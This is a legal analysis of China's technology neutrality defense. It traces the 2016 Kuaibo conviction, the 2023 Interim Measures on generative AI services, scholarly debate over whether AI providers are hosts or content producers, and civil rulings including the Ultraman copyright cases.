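# The technology neutrality defense and the liability of generative AI providers in China

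## The Kuaibo case and why the defense failed in 2016

Technology neutrality (技术中立) is an argument in Chinese law that a company that supplies a technology with lawful uses is not liable when other people use it unlawfully. Lawyers first made the argument for copying devices and file-sharing software. Since 2023, Chinese scholars and courts have debated whether it also protects companies that offer generative AI to the public.

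The value of the technology neutrality defense depends on the kind of liability at stake. In a civil case, a private claimant seeks compensation or an order to stop. An administrative case can end in a fine or another penalty from a regulator, and a criminal case can send the people who run the company to prison. The best-known Chinese test of the defense was a criminal case. In September 2016, a Beijing court convicted the company behind the video player Kuaibo (快播, also known as QVOD) and four of its executives over pornography that users circulated with it.

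### Origins in copyright law

The technology neutrality defense draws on US case law. In the Sony case of 1984, about home video recorders, the US Supreme Court held that selling a copying device does not make the seller liable for its customers' infringement if the device has substantial non-infringing uses. In the Grokster case of 2005, about file-sharing software, the court added that a distributor is liable for users' resulting infringement if it shows, by clear statements or active steps, that it intends to promote infringement. Gao Lei's (高磊) 2017 study of the criminal liability of peer-to-peer services, *论P2P共享服务提供者的刑事责任*, recommends both cases as models because they focus on how people use a technology rather than on its design.

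China's Supreme People's Court took up the same idea in guidance to lower courts dated 16 December 2011, *关于充分发挥知识产权审判职能作用推动社会主义文化大发展大繁荣和促进经济自主协调发展若干问题的意见* (2011). In point 7, the Court accepts that technology as a tool is neutral in value and has many uses. It tells judges not to blame suppliers unconditionally for infringements that their technology makes possible, since that would stifle innovation. It also tells them not to treat neutrality as absolute or let suppliers use it to escape liability they deserve, and it warns against infringement in the name of technology neutrality.

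The rule between these two warnings concerns the supplier's knowledge. If a technology has a substantial non-infringing commercial use, a court may not presume that the supplier should have known of any specific infringement, and the supplier is jointly liable only if it also helped or encouraged the infringer in some other way. If the technology has no substantial commercial use apart from infringing copyright, the court may presume that knowledge, and the supplier is jointly liable. Even in copyright cases, its usual setting, neutrality therefore governed what a claimant had to prove and never gave suppliers immunity.

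Peer-to-peer software, which lets users' computers exchange files directly, seemed to be protected. Chen Rong and Li Ning (陈容、李宁, 2010), in *《北京高院关于审理涉及网络环境下著作权纠纷案件若干问题的指导意见》之解读*, explained that the Beijing High Court's copyright guidance of that year classed peer-to-peer services with search, linking and storage as technical assistance, not direct dissemination of a work. Two years later, the Supreme People's Court's *关于审理侵害信息网络传播权民事纠纷案件适用法律若干问题的规定* (2012) provided that anyone who makes a work available without permission by uploading it to a server, or by placing it in a shared folder or file-sharing program, infringes directly. Kuaibo was in trouble because it both supplied sharing software and ran servers with films on them.

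Several rules of civil liability recur in the later debate. Chinese tort law is fault-based by default, so under Article 1165 of the Civil Code, in force since 2021, a defendant is liable only if it acted intentionally or negligently. A person who helps or induces someone else's infringement shares the liability. Copyright lawyers call this contributory infringement. For network service providers, meaning companies that host, link to or transmit users' content, the Code adds a safe harbour and an exception to it. Under Article 1195, a provider that receives notice from the right holder must take necessary measures, such as deleting the material, or be liable for the further harm. Under Article 1197, the red-flag rule, a provider that knew or should have known of an infringement and did nothing is liable even without notice.

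Both rules are older than the Code. *网络服务提供者的刑法责任比较研究* (Wang Huawei 王华伟, 2016) traces them to the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 and a Chinese regulation of 2006 modelled on it. They were heavily used by the time of the 2011 guidance. *Judicial decision to protect intellectual property* (Zhao, 2011) reported that the online marketplace Taobao had deleted more than 47 million disputed items after notices. In point 6 of the guidance, the Supreme People's Court added that providers have no general duty to review content in advance, and that a provider that fails to meet a safe harbour condition still owes no damages if it was not at fault.

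### How the player worked

Kuaibo gave away two programs, and Gao reconstructs from the judgments how they worked. A website operator who wanted to publish a film ran it through the first, QvodServer, which computed a code identifying the file and produced a link containing that code. The operator put the link on a web page, while a Kuaibo machine called a tracker recorded the operator's internet address. When a viewer clicked the link, the second program, QvodPlayer, sent the code to the tracker. The tracker looked up which online users had that file, and the player downloaded the film from their computers. Up to this point, Kuaibo's own equipment handled only codes and addresses.

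This kind of sharing is slow, especially when many people want the same file at once. Kuaibo therefore placed more than 1,000 cache servers with network operators around the country. Once viewers had requested a video often enough, a second tracker instructed a conveniently located cache server to fetch and store the file. Gao gives 20 requests in seven days as an example of the threshold. *网络缓存的法律认定及其规制* (Wu Shenkuo and He Luting 吴沈括、何露婷, 2019), an article on the legal nature of caching, gives a figure of 50 a week, based on the defendants' answers in court. When a viewer next requested the video, the system checked the cache servers first, and if one had a copy, the viewer normally received it from Kuaibo's server rather than from another user.

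In late 2013 the company changed this arrangement. Its chief executive, Wang Xin, had the technical department cut the stored films into 32-megabyte fragments and spread them over several servers, according to a passage of the appeal ruling that Wu and He quote. The player collected the fragments when someone pressed play. The court found that the company did this to avoid legal risk over copyright and obscene videos.

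### The charge, the trial and the sentences

Copyright owners sued Kuaibo before its criminal trial. Liu Weiwei and Xia Peng (刘巍巍、夏鹏, 2014) reported that the company was the defendant in more than 80 infringement suits in Shenzhen's Nanshan district between January and April 2014. Kuaibo argued that it offered no direct search, linking or download service, but the court ruled against it. In June 2014, the city's market regulator confirmed an administrative fine of 260 million yuan for copyright infringement. Kuaibo challenged the fine, pleading neutrality and the safe harbour, but the Guangdong Higher People's Court upheld the full amount, according to Commsrisk's *Huge Fine for Chinese Online Video Pirates QVOD*.

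The criminal charge was disseminating obscene materials for profit, an offence under Article 363 of the Criminal Law. It rested mainly on seized cache servers, from which police extracted 29,841 video files. Examiners classed 21,251 of the files, about 71 percent, as obscene. Wu and He, citing the judgment, count four servers, but Zuo, who covered the trial for the *South China Morning Post*, described the accusation as concerning three.

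The first hearing, on 7 and 8 January 2016, was streamed live for more than 20 hours and drew over a million viewers. Cao (2016) reported in *Watchdog issues rare comment on execs' porn prosecution* that prosecutors accused the four executives of knowingly letting users exchange illicit videos, and that all four denied the charge. Wang Xin argued that the company was not responsible for the content because its application only provided technology, an answer that many viewers liked. A commentary in Wen Hui Bao (文汇报, 2016) listed the validity of the neutrality defense among the questions that the broadcast had opened to public debate, and praised the hearing as a lesson in the right to a defense.

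By the second hearing, on 9 September, the executives had dropped the argument. All four pleaded guilty, according to Sixth Tone's *Streaming App CEO Sentenced to 42 Months for Lewd Content* (2016). Four days later, the Haidian District People's Court sentenced Wang to three years and six months in prison and fined him 1 million yuan, then about $150,000. It fined the company 10 million yuan. The three other executives each received at least three years in prison and fines of between 200,000 and 500,000 yuan, according to Cao's *Executives jailed over online pornography videos* (2016). On appeal, the Beijing First Intermediate People's Court also found the company and the executives guilty, in ruling No. 592 of 2016.

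### Why the courts rejected neutrality

Although the defendants pleaded guilty, the trial court still had to address the neutrality defense, and it first considered what kind of business Kuaibo was. In the passage that Wu and He reproduce, the judges observed that Kuaibo's central dispatch server took part whenever an operator published a video or a viewer played one, and that its cache servers stored and accelerated the popular files. They therefore concluded that the company provided an information service, which included video. The criminal law scholar Chen Xingliang considered this finding decisive because it classed Kuaibo as a content provider, and a content provider cannot simply plead neutrality.

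Gao points out that the judges found it enough that the defendants knew their system held large numbers of obscene videos. The defendants did not need to know which user had uploaded which film, or when. Gao contrasts this with the American case against Napster, a music-sharing service, where the court required specific information about infringing files before it would hold the operator liable. The Kuaibo courts did have reason to be confident that the defendants had general knowledge, however, because regulators had already penalized the company several times, and the appeal court found that it went on neglecting its duties afterwards.

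The trial court then held that Kuaibo had a legal duty to keep obscene material off its network and the means to perform it. The company could have used automatic screening or human reviewers to intervene when a viewer requested a film or when a cache server was about to store one. By knowingly failing to do so, it committed the offence through omission. The appeal court defined the duty more broadly, reasoning that peer-to-peer technology lends itself to pornography and piracy, so its operators must take care in proportion to that risk. This comes close to reversing the neutrality argument, because the technology's openness to misuse becomes a ground for a heavier duty.

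The trial judges reasoned that by fetching obscene videos, storing them on its cache servers and supplying them to viewers, Kuaibo was displaying them over the internet, and so disseminating them itself. Neutral assistance therefore did not apply as a defense, because the company was not assisting anyone. The appeal court agreed that Kuaibo had actively participated as well as failed to act, because it put no limit on what users uploaded and chose which videos to keep on its servers solely by how often they were requested.

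Profit was an element of the offence, and it also weakened the argument that Kuaibo merely made a tool. The programs were free, but Shanghai Daily's *Executives jailed for spreading video porn* reported a finding that Kuaibo earned substantial income from user fees and advertisers while hosting and streaming pornography and pirated films.

### The dispute among scholars

Criminal lawyers discuss such cases as neutral assistance (中立帮助行为), meaning everyday or business conduct that happens to further someone else's crime. The usual example is a shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife to someone who later uses it to commit murder. Before the judgment, some Chinese scholars had argued that internet companies should not be criminally liable for this kind of assistance. Wang Huawei cites Chen Hongbing, who argued in 2008 and 2009 that providing internet access, platforms or peer-to-peer software is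 neutral business conduct and should not count as aiding a crime. Liu Yanhong, another critic of the prosecution, titled a 2016 article on the case "Innocent Kuaibo and guilty thinking".

Those who wanted to draw the line within the doctrine disagreed about where to draw it. Zhou Guangquan based it on the supplier's state of mind. He argued that selling a knife is ordinary business, but a seller who watches the buyer attack someone with it and neither intervenes nor takes it back has increased the danger to the victim. Gao replies that the comparison involves a single buyer whose crime is in plain view, whereas a file-sharing network has many users, some of them law-abiding. Chen Hongbing based the line on the nature of the software. Gao rejects this too, because courts tend to underestimate the lawful uses of a new technology and may punish designs that benefit society overall.

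Gao proposes separating sharing from caching, which the courts had assessed together. Gao accepts that guilt is fairly easy to establish for caching. For sharing, Gao offers three tests taken from American writing on secondary liability: how the technology's unlawful uses weigh against its lawful ones, whether the supplier did anything specific to encourage unlawful use, and how much it would have cost to prevent that use. In Gao's view, the supplier of a technology with both lawful and unlawful uses deserves punishment if the unlawful use clearly predominates or if the supplier encouraged it, and the cost of prevention is also a factor.

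Gao does not apply the tests to Kuaibo, and the evidence on them is mixed. On the first test, the 71 percent figure is weaker evidence against the company than it looks. It comes from three or four cache servers out of more than 1,000, and those servers stored only what viewers requested most, so it represents the popular files on a few machines better than the whole network. On encouragement, Gao reports no finding that Kuaibo promoted its player for pornography. The company looks weakest on the cost of prevention, though the courts gave few details. Gao compares the judgment unfavourably with a Taiwanese case about the music service Kuro, in which the court identified four points in a search and download at which the operator could have filtered files. The Kuaibo judges mentioned keyword blocking but did not establish whether it would have worked on the sharing side, the caching side or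 both.

Several leading scholars considered all this secondary because they thought the caching was enough to decide the case. Zhang Mingkai wrote that pulling obscene files onto one's own servers and supplying them to users is itself the crime of dissemination, so no theory of neutral assistance can apply. Fan Jun, vice-president of the Haidian court, defended the same view. Fan argued that Kuaibo engaged in "conscious, active conduct" towards illicit videos because its cache servers held little besides pornography and pirated films, and its dispatch system delivered them whenever a viewer's download was too slow.

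Wu and He object that this confuses a technical event with a legal act. Data on the internet always travels by repeated copying, so every network spreads information in the technical sense. They argue that because the Criminal Law lists "disseminate" alongside verbs such as "produce", "copy" and "sell", it must also mean something a person does purposely and on their own initiative. A cache server applies one rule to all files and does not distinguish a lawful film from an obscene one. In their view, inferring intention from the cache's contents means reasoning backwards from effect to act. They compare this inference to an investigation of a firm that keeps accounts only for its illegal trade. An investigator who finds only illegal entries cannot conclude that the whole business is illegal.

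The point about inference is good, but it is much weaker for the period after late 2013. The appeal court found that by then the executives had reorganized the storage because they feared the legal consequences of what was in it. It is hard to call people passive when they know what an automatic system delivers and rebuild it to reduce their own legal exposure while deliveries continue. Wu and He themselves conclude that Kuaibo failed in its duty to manage the security of its network. In their view, the company could have caught known illegal videos, even in fragments, by automatically comparing file fingerprints, or at least required users to register under their real names.

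Much of the dispute was about why Kuaibo was guilty, and the answer affects other companies. A conviction based on its caching would not extend to firms that only distribute sharing software, but one based on its failure to supervise would expose every service that has a regulatory duty and some technical means of control. Gao illustrates the reach of the second reason with a 2015 case from Zhejiang province. The owner of a WeChat group with more than 200 members did nothing while one of them posted 121 obscene videos, and the court convicted both of joint dissemination. Gao would limit such liability to cases where the direct offenders are too numerous to trace, and would make it lighter when a network's design gives its operator less control.

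### The two offences of November 2015

While the Kuaibo prosecution was under way, the legislature passed the Ninth Amendment to the Criminal Law, which made failure to supervise and knowing assistance offences. The amendment took effect on 1 November 2015, after the conduct in the case, and the courts convicted under the older obscenity offence.

Article 286-1 makes it a crime to refuse to perform network security duties, with a maximum penalty of three years in prison. According to Wang Huawei, a network service provider commits the offense if it neglects a security management duty set by law or administrative regulation, a regulator orders it to correct the failure, it refuses, and a serious result follows. Such results include the mass spread of illegal information, a leak of user data with grave consequences, and the loss of criminal evidence.

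Article 287-2 covers aiding information network crime and does not require a regulator to have acted first. It applies to anyone who knows that others are using networks to commit crimes and gives them technical support, such as internet access, hosting, storage or transmission, or helps with advertising or payments, if the circumstances are serious. The maximum sentence is again three years. The offence comes close to settling the neutral assistance debate by statute, because it names the ordinary services that scholars had called neutral and makes supplying them punishable once the supplier knows of the crime. Wang Huawei criticizes it for treating all these services alike. A company that only carries data has little power over content, while one that stores data can delete it, so Wang Huawei thinks only the carrier still has some claim to neutrality.

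Prosecutors have seldom used Article 286-1, probably because a provider can neglect its duties for years and still avoid liability by obeying the first formal order to correct them. A case therefore needs both a documented order and a company that defied it. Wang Huawei also notes that the article leaves "network service provider" undefined, and other scholars have complained that the scope of the security duty is unclear. Facts that satisfy every element of the offence will often support a more serious charge too, and both new articles direct courts to convict under whichever provision carries the heavier penalty. For a company in Kuaibo's position, that would still be the obscenity offence, which prosecutors later used against the developers of an AI chat application.

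## The 2023 Interim Measures and the scholars' debate on provider liability

Kuaibo distributed films made by others, but a generative AI service composes a new text or image for each request, so its operator cannot as easily attribute the content to someone else. In 2023, Chinese regulators gave companies that offer these services the responsibilities of a "content producer" (网络信息内容生产者), a status that already applied to people who make or publish material online. The regulators did not settle whether these companies must also compensate people harmed by the output, and legal scholars have debated the question since.

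### What the Measures require

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), on 10 July. The Measures took effect on 15 August. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Article 22 defines a provider as any organisation or individual that uses generative AI to offer such a service, including through a programming interface, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. A company can therefore be a provider without having trained the model it uses.

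The Measures do not define "the public", which matters for companies that sell model access only to businesses. *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》的五大要点解读*, a law firm commentary by Chen Xiaoxia (陈晓霞, 2023), would exclude services for specific corporate customers from the term. *A Red Flag?* (Abiri and Huang, 2023) reads it more broadly, to include business customers if the provider has not determined in advance who they will be.

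Article 9 holds providers responsible as content producers "in accordance with the law". The term "content producer" comes from a 2020 regulation on online content and covers anyone who makes, copies or publishes such content. Producers may not create unlawful material and must take steps against harmful material.

Several more specific duties matter in later court cases. Under Article 7, providers must train on data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and have a legal ground, such as consent, for using personal information. Article 12 requires them to label generated images and videos, and Article 15 requires a complaints channel with published procedures and response times. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers unlawful output must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training,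 and report it to the authorities. If the provider discovers a user breaking the law with the service, it must keep records, report the user and take measures such as a warning, restrictions or suspension.

The April 2023 draft, which Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, was stricter than the final Interim Measures in several ways.

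| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's status | Producer "of the content generated by the product" | Content producer "in accordance with the law" |
| Accuracy of output | Output must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure that data are accurate | Provider must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
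| Unlawful output | Filter it and, within three months, prevent its repetition by retraining or similar means | Stop, remove, correct and report it, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
| Fines where no other law sets a penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

The draft's accuracy rule would have been impossible to satisfy, because language models hallucinate, meaning that they state falsehoods as fact. Abiri and Huang report that critics at a seminar on the draft objected that it would make companies carry risks they could not control. The final text also expressly excludes research and internal use that involve no service to the public. Duan Zhichao, Cai Kemeng and Jin Jin (段志超、蔡克蒙、金今, 2023), in *平衡与发展*, welcomed this exclusion as a relief for both model developers and companies that use AI to improve their own work.

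Commentators disagree about how strict the final Measures are. Abiri and Huang call their approach outcome-based liability. They note that the Measures have no exemption for providers that took due care, and argue that Chinese law usually judges whether a measure was "effective" by its result. Cheng Xiao (程啸, 2026), in *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任*, an article on AI and defamation, reads the same provisions as duties of conduct, under which a provider that took the required precautions has complied even if the model still produces something false. Angela Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, sees the Measures mainly as a signal of support for the industry and thinks they do little to protect the public.

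The changes from the draft support Cheng's reading. The regulators replaced the requirement that output be accurate with a requirement that providers try to improve accuracy, and the duty to stop unlawful output begins only when the provider discovers it.

### Does the label decide civil liability?

Under the Civil Code, an internet company's liability depends on whose content causes the harm. The company is liable for its own content like any other wrongdoer, but for content that users post, it can rely on the safe harbour, subject to the red-flag rule. Xiong Qi (熊琦, 2025), in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, points out that Chinese law uses the term "network service provider" in both situations. The dispute is therefore about whether a generative AI provider may rely on the rules for other people's content.

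Xiong argues that Article 9 cannot settle this question. The Measures implement the Cybersecurity Law and similar statutes, which serve national security and the public interest, so in Xiong's view the Measures cannot be the direct basis of a private copyright claim. Xiong also finds them inconsistent, since Article 22 describes a company as a service provider and Article 9 treats the same company as a content producer.

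The text of the Measures supports Xiong's first point. Article 21 lists administrative, public-order and criminal consequences but does not mention compensation. Even the 2020 regulation that introduced the label leaves civil liability to other law, in a provision that Abiri and Huang quote. The Measures can still affect a civil case, because a court may treat the breach of a regulatory duty as negligence.

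### The case for the safe harbour

Xiong argues that a company's status in copyright law depends on what it does. A provider delivers the infringing picture only to the user who asked for it, without having stored it in advance, and that user decides whether to publish it. Xiong concludes that the provider does not itself make the work available to the public and remains a network service provider entitled to the safe harbour.

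No existing category fits exactly, so Xiong applies the rules for storage services and search engines by analogy. Chinese courts do not expect a search engine to check every result in advance, but they are more willing to presume that it knew of an infringement if it actively selected the links. Similarly, Xiong would presume that a provider knew of an infringement if it had steered users towards infringing prompts. A provider that only responds to what users type would have to do only what its technical ability to manage information allows.

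After notice, a host can delete the offending file, but an AI provider's model may generate something similar for the next user. The copyright filters on video sites help little here, because they compare uploads with a stored original and a model's output varies. Xiong would require providers to change a model's parameters (the numerical values, set during training, that determine its output) only where evidence shows that a particular prompt reliably reproduces a protected work. In other cases, Xiong would have the provider mark disputed output as possibly infringing and give users a way to contest the complaint.

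Xiong rejects a duty to adjust the model in advance because engineers cannot yet tell which training data caused a given resemblance. But some precautions do not require knowing the cause. In *论生成式人工智能版权侵权"双阶"避风港规则的构建*, Huang Yuye and Yang Yinan (黄玉烨、杨依楠, 2024) propose protecting providers at the output stage only if they take steps such as removing duplicate works from the training data and reducing overfitting, a model's tendency to reproduce its training examples instead of learning general patterns.

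The comparison with search engines has a larger weakness. A search result leads to a page that someone else wrote, and the injured person can sue that author. If a chatbot invents an accusation, there is no such page and so no other author to sue.

A provider may also have to act on notices even if it is not a neutral intermediary. In *论通知规则在生成式人工智能侵权中的适用*, Xu Wei (徐伟, 2024) argues that the notice rule is a ground for imposing liability, not an exemption, so it applies directly to generative AI. The person giving notice could identify the output with screenshots and a record of the conversation. The provider would then have to prevent the model from generating it again for a certain period, within limits that depend on the technology and the business.

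### Positions between host and author

In *生成式人工智能服务提供者间接侵权责任的承担与限制*, Yang Xianbin (杨显滨, 2024) treats the provider as both a content producer and a platform manager, with a duty of safety that includes reviewing content. If the provider breaches that duty, its liability is normally supplementary, meaning that it pays only what the direct wrongdoer cannot and may then recover the money from that person. If the provider knew or should have known of the infringement, it is jointly liable, so the victim can claim the full amount from it, and punitive damages are possible. Yang Xianbin would still allow safe harbour exemptions in some types of case.

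This arrangement works when a user deliberately asks for a defamatory picture and circulates it, but it is much less suited to hallucinations. A user who asks an innocent question and receives a false accusation in reply has done nothing wrong, so there is no primary wrongdoer whose liability the provider's could supplement.

Zhang Hongtao and Zhang Han (张洪涛、张瀚, 2024), in *生成式人工智能产品责任认定研究*, also reject the safe harbour analogy and turn to the safety duty that the law imposes on managers of shops and other public places. Another article, *生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权责任的体系解构与制度重构*, proposes a category of "new network service provider" for companies whose technical architecture is neutral but whose systems intervene in the content. These providers would have to prevent harm as well as respond to complaints. Yuan Feng (袁锋, 2024), in *人工智能服务提供者的版权侵权责任研究*, specifies similar preventive duties for copyright: transparency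 about training data, necessary review of output and measures to stop infringing content from reappearing.

These proposals still use the vocabulary of network services, but they remove much of the technology neutrality defense, because a company that must review what its model generates can no longer simply wait for a notice.

### Output as the provider's own act

Cheng abandons the intermediary model altogether. An AI system has no legal personality and no property from which to pay damages, so the law must attribute its output to a person or company. Cheng treats the output as the provider's own act, so the provider cannot avoid liability by showing that it had received no notice or did not know of the statement. Zhou Xuefeng made a similar argument in 2023, that the provider of a large language model creates and publishes what the model generates.

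Cheng argues that a false statement causes no legal injury to reputation until a third person learns of it, because reputation is what other people think of someone. The provider is therefore not liable for every falsehood. If an actor asks a chatbot about his own taxes and it falsely answers that he was punished for evasion, there is normally no publication unless at least one other user receives the same answer. Cheng makes an exception where others are quite likely to obtain the statement, for example because the claimant is a well-known public figure.

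The claimant must also prove fault to obtain damages. An order to stop the infringement requires no fault, so a careful provider may still have to act. In Cheng's scheme, the court first asks whether the provider breached a statutory duty, such as those in the Measures on data quality or unlawful output. A breach counts as negligence. If the provider breached no such duty, the court asks whether it could have prevented the falsehood with the technology available at the time.

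Cheng expects a provider whose model uses web search to make reasonable checks, because the provider then resembles someone who republishes other people's reports. A genuine link that supports the statement is enough, even if the linked page turns out to be wrong, but citing a page that does not exist is negligent. When the model answers from its parameters alone, Cheng thinks the court should consider how hard hallucinations are to eliminate.

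Other proposals would make it easier for claimants to win. Xu Wei (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, lists two expert drafts of a Chinese AI law that would presume fault, so the provider would have to prove that it had been careful. One draft applies the presumption generally, and the other only to "critical" AI. A presumption is attractive in practice because the provider holds the training records and test results.

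Xu Wei went further in a 2024 article and favoured strict liability, meaning liability without fault. Under a fault rule, the victim goes uncompensated if the provider took every required precaution and the model still caused harm. The opposing worry is that strict liability would make companies pay for errors that nobody yet knows how to prevent.

Xu Wei's later work on damages makes strict liability look less severe. Xu Wei recommends modest awards because typically only the user who asked sees the output and the provider rarely intends the harm. Each victim loses little and few sue, so Xu Wei doubts that compensation alone would deter providers and wants administrative penalties as well.

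### How neutral is a generative model?

A video host receives files that someone else has made, whereas a language model computes an answer to each user's prompt, using statistical patterns it learned from large amounts of text. During training, people rate sample answers, and developers use the ratings to adjust what the model tends to produce.

Defenders of neutrality such as Xiong emphasize that users decide what to request and that the provider cannot determine what any one answer will contain, since even identical prompts can yield different output. Xu Wei partly agrees, arguing that a provider can foresee that its model will sometimes produce infringing content, but not what that content will be.

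Cheng replies that developers can control a model's output without approving each sentence. They choose the data, set the rules for annotating it (attaching labels to training examples), and design the model and its training goals. These choices set the probabilities from which every answer is generated, though the user's prompt also contributes to the result.

Cheng is more persuasive on authorship, and the unpredictability matters mainly for fault. A company that could not have foreseen a particular falsehood may have been careful, but that does not make the falsehood the user's statement. Cheng's argument is weaker against companies that only connect to someone else's model. They are also providers under Article 22, but they chose neither the data nor the training method. They did choose the model and the service they built on it, which is a reason to expect some care from them, but not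 the same control as from companies that train their own models.

The user's share of liability also depends on the prompt. Cheng borrows an example from the American scholars Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley about a man called Brian Lee. If a user asks what crimes Lee has committed and the model invents a robbery, the false statement originates with the model. If the user asks for a story in which Lee commits a robbery, the model has written fiction as requested, and a user who passes it on without saying it is fiction may be liable. A request for facts to support the claim that Lee robbed someone is harder to classify, because the user may want fiction or may believe the accusation.

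Wang and Gu (2026), in *Typological Reconstruction of Safe Harbor Rules for Generative AI Service Providers*, propose a safe harbour graded by how far the output departs from the prompt. Where the output barely changes what the user entered, they see a high risk of infringement and require warnings and prompt blocking. Where the model has independently transformed the input, they would hold the provider liable only if it had actual knowledge. This is sensible for copyright, since greater transformation makes copying less likely. But for defamation it would often protect providers in the wrong cases, because a model that invents a crime in response to an innocent question has departed far from the prompt.

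The reasoning in Kuaibo applies only partly to these services. The convictions relied on copies of other people's films in the company's caches, whereas an AI provider need not hold an unlawful text or picture before someone requests it. The mix of lawful and unlawful uses, one of Gao's tests for file-sharing services, also favours providers of general-purpose chatbots. But Kuaibo's dispatch server took part in every playback, just as an online AI service processes every request. The courts also relied on Kuaibo's duty to supervise and its ability to do so, and Article 14 now explicitly requires AI providers to act on unlawful output they discover.

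Gao's test of the cost of prevention produces a mixed result. Providers may be able to block a known prompt at little cost, but none can guarantee that differently worded requests will never produce similar material.

### Neutrality as a justification for training

Some scholars instead use technology neutrality to justify training models on copyrighted works without permission. In *技术中立视角下人工智能模型训练的著作权合理使用*, Xu Xiaoben (徐小奔, 2024) treats it as a principle that favors technical progress and has guided copyright exceptions as copying and communication technologies have changed. Xu argues that training models on works in bulk serves a legitimate purpose because models are a basic resource with broad public benefits. Xu also argues that this training leaves the normal use of the works intact, and that owners who object can use technical barriers against automated collection.

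If courts accepted this argument, training would not infringe copyright and would to that extent comply with Article 7. The argument would not excuse the model's output, because copying a novel to train a model and generating a close imitation of it for a user are separate acts. Output that falsely accuses someone may not involve copyright at all. Xu Xiaoben accepts the distinction between training and output, and would give developers a duty of care, based on the safe harbour, to prevent misuse of the finished model.

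Huang Yuye and Yang Yinan turn it into two sets of conditions. Developers could train on works without prior permission, and without having to make the model unlearn a work later, if they disclosed information, respected owners' reservations of rights, gained no direct economic benefit and paid collective compensation. They would have to meet separate conditions to be protected for what the model generates, including a complaints procedure and copyright filtering on request.

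## Civil rulings on AI-generated content up to mid-2026

Chinese civil courts were deciding cases about generative AI's output while scholars still debated which rules should govern the technology. Precedents do not bind Chinese courts (Ran, Huang and colleagues, *China GenAI Litigation Update*, 2026), so each ruling shows only how one court reasoned. Few defendants are known to have pleaded technology neutrality by name. According to reports, Baidu did so when a lawyer sued it over an invented criminal record, and so did the operators of a tool that wrote fake product recommendations. Other companies argued that they were intermediaries, that someone else had supplied the technology, or that they had taken reasonable care.

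### The AI companion case

The earliest case predates the current generation of chatbots. A public figure surnamed He sued the developer of a bookkeeping app in the Beijing Internet Court, in a case Xu Wei cites under a 2020 docket number. The app let users create an "AI companion", and many based theirs on the plaintiff. They gave the companion the plaintiff's name and photographs and chose its relationship to them, such as romantic partner or sibling.

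According to the Beijing Internet Court's summary in *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), the company added an algorithm that sorted the companions by relationship and recommended the He character to other users. It also added a "training" feature that let users upload text, pictures and animated expressions, which the software filtered and sorted with the help of some users. The app used this material in conversations to send users pictures of He and flirtatious lines.

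The court held that the company had infringed He's rights to name and likeness and his general right to dignity and personal freedom. It distinguished the app from a service that merely accepts uploads, because the company's rules and algorithms organized and encouraged users to make the infringing material, and this design determined the app's core function. The company was therefore "no longer a neutral technical service provider" and was liable as a provider of content. The court ordered a public apology and compensation for economic loss and emotional distress, but its summary omits the amount. The company appealed but then withdrew. The summary does not mention a neutrality plea, so the court may have introduced the word "neutral" itself.

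Under this reasoning, not every company that runs an AI product is a provider of content. The same court later heard a voice actor's claim over a text-to-speech product that a software company had built from the actor's recordings. It ordered the software company and the firm that had supplied the recordings to pay damages. It found that a platform that had only connected to the finished product was not at fault and owed no damages, but ordered it to apologize in writing.

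### The Ultraman cases

In the two best-known copyright rulings, the same Shanghai company sued over Ultraman, a Japanese superhero to which it holds rights. In the Guangzhou case, the defendant's website offered chat and image generation through another company's model. When asked to "generate an Ultraman Dyna", it returned a picture resembling the character.

The Guangzhou Internet Court ruled on 8 February 2024, about a month after the claimant filed the case. According to Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* (2024), the court found that some pictures reproduced the Ultraman character and others adapted it by combining original features with new ones. The company argued that it had outsourced image generation to the model's supplier, which was not a party to the case. The court rejected this defense and ordered the company to prevent similar pictures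 with measures such as keyword filters. It refused to order the removal of Ultraman images from the training data because the company had not trained the model.

The court considered fault only when it turned to damages. Drawing on the Interim Measures, it held that the company's duty of care included providing a complaints channel, warnings to users and labels on generated pictures, and it found the company at fault. The claimant had asked for 300,000 yuan and received 10,000, including expenses. The court took into account the company's efforts to prevent further infringement and the limited reach of the pictures.

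The court also did not decide whether the website had communicated the work to the public. Xiong argues that it had not if only the requesting user receives the picture. The court did not need to resolve this, because copying and adapting a work can infringe copyright even if the work is not communicated to the public. Ran and colleagues report that the court found an infringement of the communication right, but Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, agree with Bird & Bird that the ruling covered reproduction and adaptation.

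The claimant filed the second case on 20 February 2024, twelve days after the Guangzhou ruling, according to CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*. Users had a larger role in this case. The platform let them upload pictures and train a LoRA model, a small add-on that steers an existing image model towards a particular subject or style. Once a user had shared an Ultraman add-on, others could use it to generate recognizable pictures of the character. The platform featured such pictures and add-ons on its home page.

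The operator relied on the safe harbour, arguing that it only integrated open-source models that others had uploaded, and that users supplied the training pictures. On 25 September 2024, the Hangzhou Internet Court agreed that the company had not infringed directly, because users gave the commands and chose the audience. The judges also accepted that a provider cannot fully monitor its models' output and has no general duty to screen it in advance. But they held the company liable for contributory infringement, because it should have known what users were doing and had not taken reasonable care.

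Meuwissen, Chen and Xia explain the court's reasoning in a commentary for the law firm Hogan Lovells. Ultraman is famous, and the infringing pictures were on the company's home page. The platform earned money from memberships and points, and rewarded users for publishing models. It stated in its terms that it would not review uploads, and it had no conspicuous complaints channel. The court also reasoned that an Ultraman add-on reproduces the character consistently, unlike ordinary AI output, which is unpredictable. This counters part of the neutrality argument, because a provider can hardly call an infringement unforeseeable when it hosts an add-on made to produce that character.

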